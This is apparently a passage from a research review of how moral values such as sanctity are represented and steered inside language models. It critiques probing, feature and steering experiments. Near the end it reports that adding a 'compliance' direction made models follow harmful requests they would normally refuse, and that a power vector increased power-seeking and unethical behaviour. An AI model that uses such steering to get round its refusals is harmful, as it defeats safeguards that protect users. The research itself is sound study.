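Even within one model, the sanctity vector depends on the texts used to build it. Reblitz-Richardson built two vectors for the same 7-billion-parameter model, one from the new sentence pairs and one from the original vignettes. Their cosine similarity was 0.20. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so these two agree more than chance would explain, but they are still about 78 degrees apart.

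### Does separation count against a harm-based theory?

Yu and colleagues think their results bear on human psychology. They argue that separate directions for sanctity, care and the other moral foundations would support pluralist theories of morality over the dyadic theory, which holds that people condemn acts to the extent that they see harm in them.

The inference does not work as it stands, because a vector could also separate scenes of burglary from scenes of assault, even though both are harmful. Sanctity scenes mention corpses, sex and food, while authority scenes mention teachers and bosses, so a model that only tracked topics would separate them too. The dyadic theory is about why people condemn these acts, and it allows the acts to differ in every other way. An appendix to the same paper includes the more careful statement that the results should not be read as a direct test of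 Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human thinking.

The foundations also don't seem to be a major way in which models organize moral text. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the activations of moral sentences without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, with agreement peaking at 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Finding a direction for a foundation with a classifier therefore doesn't show that the direction is important in the model.

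An experiment on the reasons for condemnation would be more relevant. A researcher could remove the care direction from each activation,

h′ = h − (v_care · h) v_care,

and then ask the model to rate the vignettes. If the ratings of cruelty fell and those of the morgue scene did not, the model's condemnation of sanctity violations would not depend on that representation of harm. That would still be a finding about a model of human text, and psychologists would have to decide how much it says about people.

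### Features within the sanctity vector

One vector may mix several ideas, as the word "purity" does among psychologists. To pull them apart, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 directions to draw from, and at most 64 can be present at a time. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to one recognizable idea. For example, the activation for a sentence about a saint might be mostly a feature for piety plus a feature for medieval history.

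For each foundation, the researchers selected the ten features at each layer whose directions were most similar to the foundation's vector. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most, and GPT-5.1 described what those passages had in common. Three psychologists and two computer science students checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them. Only four of the features in the published tables belong to sanctity.

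| Model | Layer | Description of the feature | Example of a passage that activates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 11 | Praise of virtuous women and piety | A life of St Matilda |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 15 | Health, immunity and purity from disease | Technical terms about how the body breaks down drugs |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 15 | Religious and moral education of Christian children | An invitation to teach children the Bible |
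| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 19 | Modern problems such as declining health | A complaint that chemicals poison our bodies |

Two of the features are about religion and two are about the body, and none obviously covers both. This fits the suspicion that sanctity is more than one concern, but four features are too few to show it. Some of the labels are also too broadly applied. For example, a passage on drug metabolism has no clear connection with purity. The tables for the two Qwen models list no sanctity features, but the web sample may just have contained too few suitable passages, which is how Yu and colleagues explain the complete absence of loyalty features.

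### Adding the vector

To find out whether a direction affects a model's answers, researchers can add it to the activation while the model is running and see what changes. This is called steering:

h′ = h + αv.

In the two-number example, adding 5v to the parking-ticket post changes its activation from (3, −1) to (6, 3) and raises its sanctity score from 1.0 to 6.0. A negative α lowers the score. Activations in some models contain many more numbers, and much larger ones, than in others, so Yu and colleagues set α as a fraction, ρ, of the typical vector length of an activation at that layer. They tried seven values of ρ from −0.20 to 0.20.

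In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's expected MFQ-2 score, computed from token probabilities, rose in a nearly straight line as ρ increased. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of α added 0.187 points to the sanctity score, compared with 0.239 for care and 0.041 for authority.

The figure of 68 out of 70 sounds stronger than it is. For a small push, almost any smooth response looks like a straight line,

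S(ρ) ≈ S(0) + S′(0) ρ,

so the straightness says little about sanctity. The upward slope is more informative, but for each foundation they chose the layer with the steepest upward slope among those that passed a test of fit. A vector with no connection to sanctity might push the score up at some layers and down at others, and this procedure would report one of the layers where it went up. Random directions put through the same selection would show how often that happens, but Yu and colleagues report no steering results for any.

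The size of the effect varied greatly. In Mistral-7B, the slope was 0.13 before post-training and 2.62 after it. At the strongest setting, these slopes amount to a change of 0.03 points in the base model and 0.52 in the tuned one, and the larger change is harder to attribute to chance. Post-training also made Llama 3.1 8B easier to steer, but it made all four Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

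Another gap is that Yu and colleagues report only the score of the foundation they were steering, so a vector that made the model agree more with everything would also have passed their test. Steering sanctity could also change the other foundations. If the sanctity vector v has a cosine similarity of *c* with the care vector, then adding αv to an activation also raises its care score by αc. Some of that similarity may come from the method, because every foundation vector uses the same convention scenes for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson showed how large this effect can be with six concepts unrelated to morality, such as tense and topic. The concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.53 when they all used the same neutral sentences, and 0.013 when each had its own matched ones. The effect should be smaller for sanctity, because convention scenes resemble sanctity scenes more than neutral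 sentences do.

### Steering with features

The researchers also steered four models with the sum of the ten selected features instead of the vector. The features had a larger effect than the vector in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. The researchers take this as evidence that the features they had interpreted control the models' moral answers.

But they chose the ten features for their similarity to the vector, not for their meaning, so most of the features behind the sanctity result may have no recognizable connection with sanctity. The combination also partly rebuilds the original vector. If each of ten features has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the vector and they have nothing else in common, their sum has a similarity of

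10 × 0.2 / √(100 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.96) ≈ 0.54.

Steering that has a larger effect may also be less precise. Feature steering lowered the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by up to 3.45 percentage points, while vector steering of the same strength lowered it by at most 0.6. The losses in the other models were mostly small. The tuned Qwen3 model scored only 26.45% before any steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its exam results cannot show whether steering did damage. They also cast doubt on its questionnaire scores, because the researchers computed both from token probabilities in the same way. This model was the only one with combinations that failed the straight-line test.

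In all these experiments, the researchers changed the activation at the last token of the prompt and read the probabilities of the ratings. They showed that a vector built from vignettes can change answers to a questionnaire, a link between two instruments that Nunes and colleagues failed to find in GPT-4. The models produced no text, so the experiments did not test whether a steered model would, for example, write more reverently about the dead.

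### Transfer to other values and to politics

Yu and colleagues address the worry about relying on one questionnaire by also testing steered models with 21 questions on Schwartz's basic values and one on political views, on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. They reason that if steering changes a model's moral outlook, it should also change answers on instruments from other theories, in the directions that research on people predicts.

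This test used a vector that runs from authority to care. Pushing towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the model more liberal. On the Schwartz questions, 64 of 84 slopes (76%) had the predicted sign. The 84 slopes are not independent, because two of the six outcomes for each model are broader scores that include the other four. The count also includes very small slopes, such as +0.001 for benevolence in one Qwen model. Still, some models, including the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the base Qwen2.5-7B, showed sizeable and consistent effects that would be hard to explain by chance.

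The answer to the political question moved in the predicted direction in only four of the 14 models. It moved in the opposite direction in six and did not move measurably in the other four. Yu and colleagues point out that a single question is a noisy measure and that tuned models learn not to describe their own politics. That training could explain the four models that did not move, which were all tuned, but not why four base models, which had not had it, became more conservative when pushed towards care.

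Nobody steered sanctity in the transfer test, so this reply does not help with sanctity. A sanctity vector might raise tradition, or it might affect only questions about bodies and sex. The Schwartz test is also a questionnaire, like the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

### Is a prompted value the same as a default one?

A reflection or persona that makes a model express sanctity might strengthen the mechanism the model already uses when it mentions the sacred unprompted, or it might work through something else, such as a general habit of following the prompt. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* for Schwartz's ten values, which don't include sanctity. The nearest is tradition.

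They gave models 26,334 real questions from chatbot users, once without any instruction about values and once with a prompt telling the model that it held a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the difference between the two groups' average activations gave a default vector (which they call intrinsic) and a prompted vector.

The two vectors for a value overlapped but were not the same. To see what each could do alone, Han and colleagues removed the part that pointed along the other:

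v_default only = v_default − [(v_default · v_prompted) / (v_prompted · v_prompted)] v_prompted.

If a default sanctity vector were (3, 4) and a prompted one (5, 0), the part found only in the default vector would be (0, 4). The table shows the average increase in the target value when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was steered with each vector, across the ten values and five languages. For the free answers, the model answered the same questionnaire in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

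| Vector and test | Whole vector | Overlap removed | Share of effect left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default, ratings from 1 to 6 | +1.74 | +0.47 | 27% |
| Prompted, ratings from 1 to 6 | +2.21 | +1.62 | 73% |
| Default, free answers from 0 to 10 | +0.98 | +0.48 | 49% |
| Prompted, free answers from 0 to 10 | +1.04 | +0.52 | 50% |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector keeps most of its effect on ratings, while the default vector loses most of its effect. In free answers, the two vectors are about equal. The part specific to prompting therefore seems especially good at changing ratings, as one would expect if prompts can produce superficial elicitation. The whole prompted vector also moved ratings by 44% of the scale's range and free answers by only 10%, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison without the overlap because the two scales may not be comparable.

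Han and colleagues then subtracted the default vector from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, although the values have little in common. The researchers interpret the shared direction as compliance with instructions. Adding this direction made models follow unrelated instructions more readily, including harmful requests they would normally refuse.

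The default vectors produced more varied writing than the prompted ones. When steered toward achievement, models given the default vector often used words like "work" and "project", while those given the prompted vector kept repeating "achievement" and "goals". If sanctity behaves the same way, a prompted model would tend to call things sacred, while a model drawing on its default mechanism might describe someone taking off their shoes at a temple door.

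Steering can change a model's behavior as well as its answers about values. Han and colleagues found that the power vector increased power-seeking and unethical behavior on a benchmark that measures both, while the benevolence vector reduced them. A comparable test for sanctity would be to steer a model as it continues the MoralPrompt openings and compare the violation rates.

The same method could also test how much Bai and colleagues' sanctity reflection depends on compliance. The reflection describes a person and gives the model no instruction, so it may depend less on compliance than a prompt that says "You value sanctity". A researcher could build a vector from the model's answers when the reflection is in the prompt, then measure how much of the vector lies along the compliance direction.
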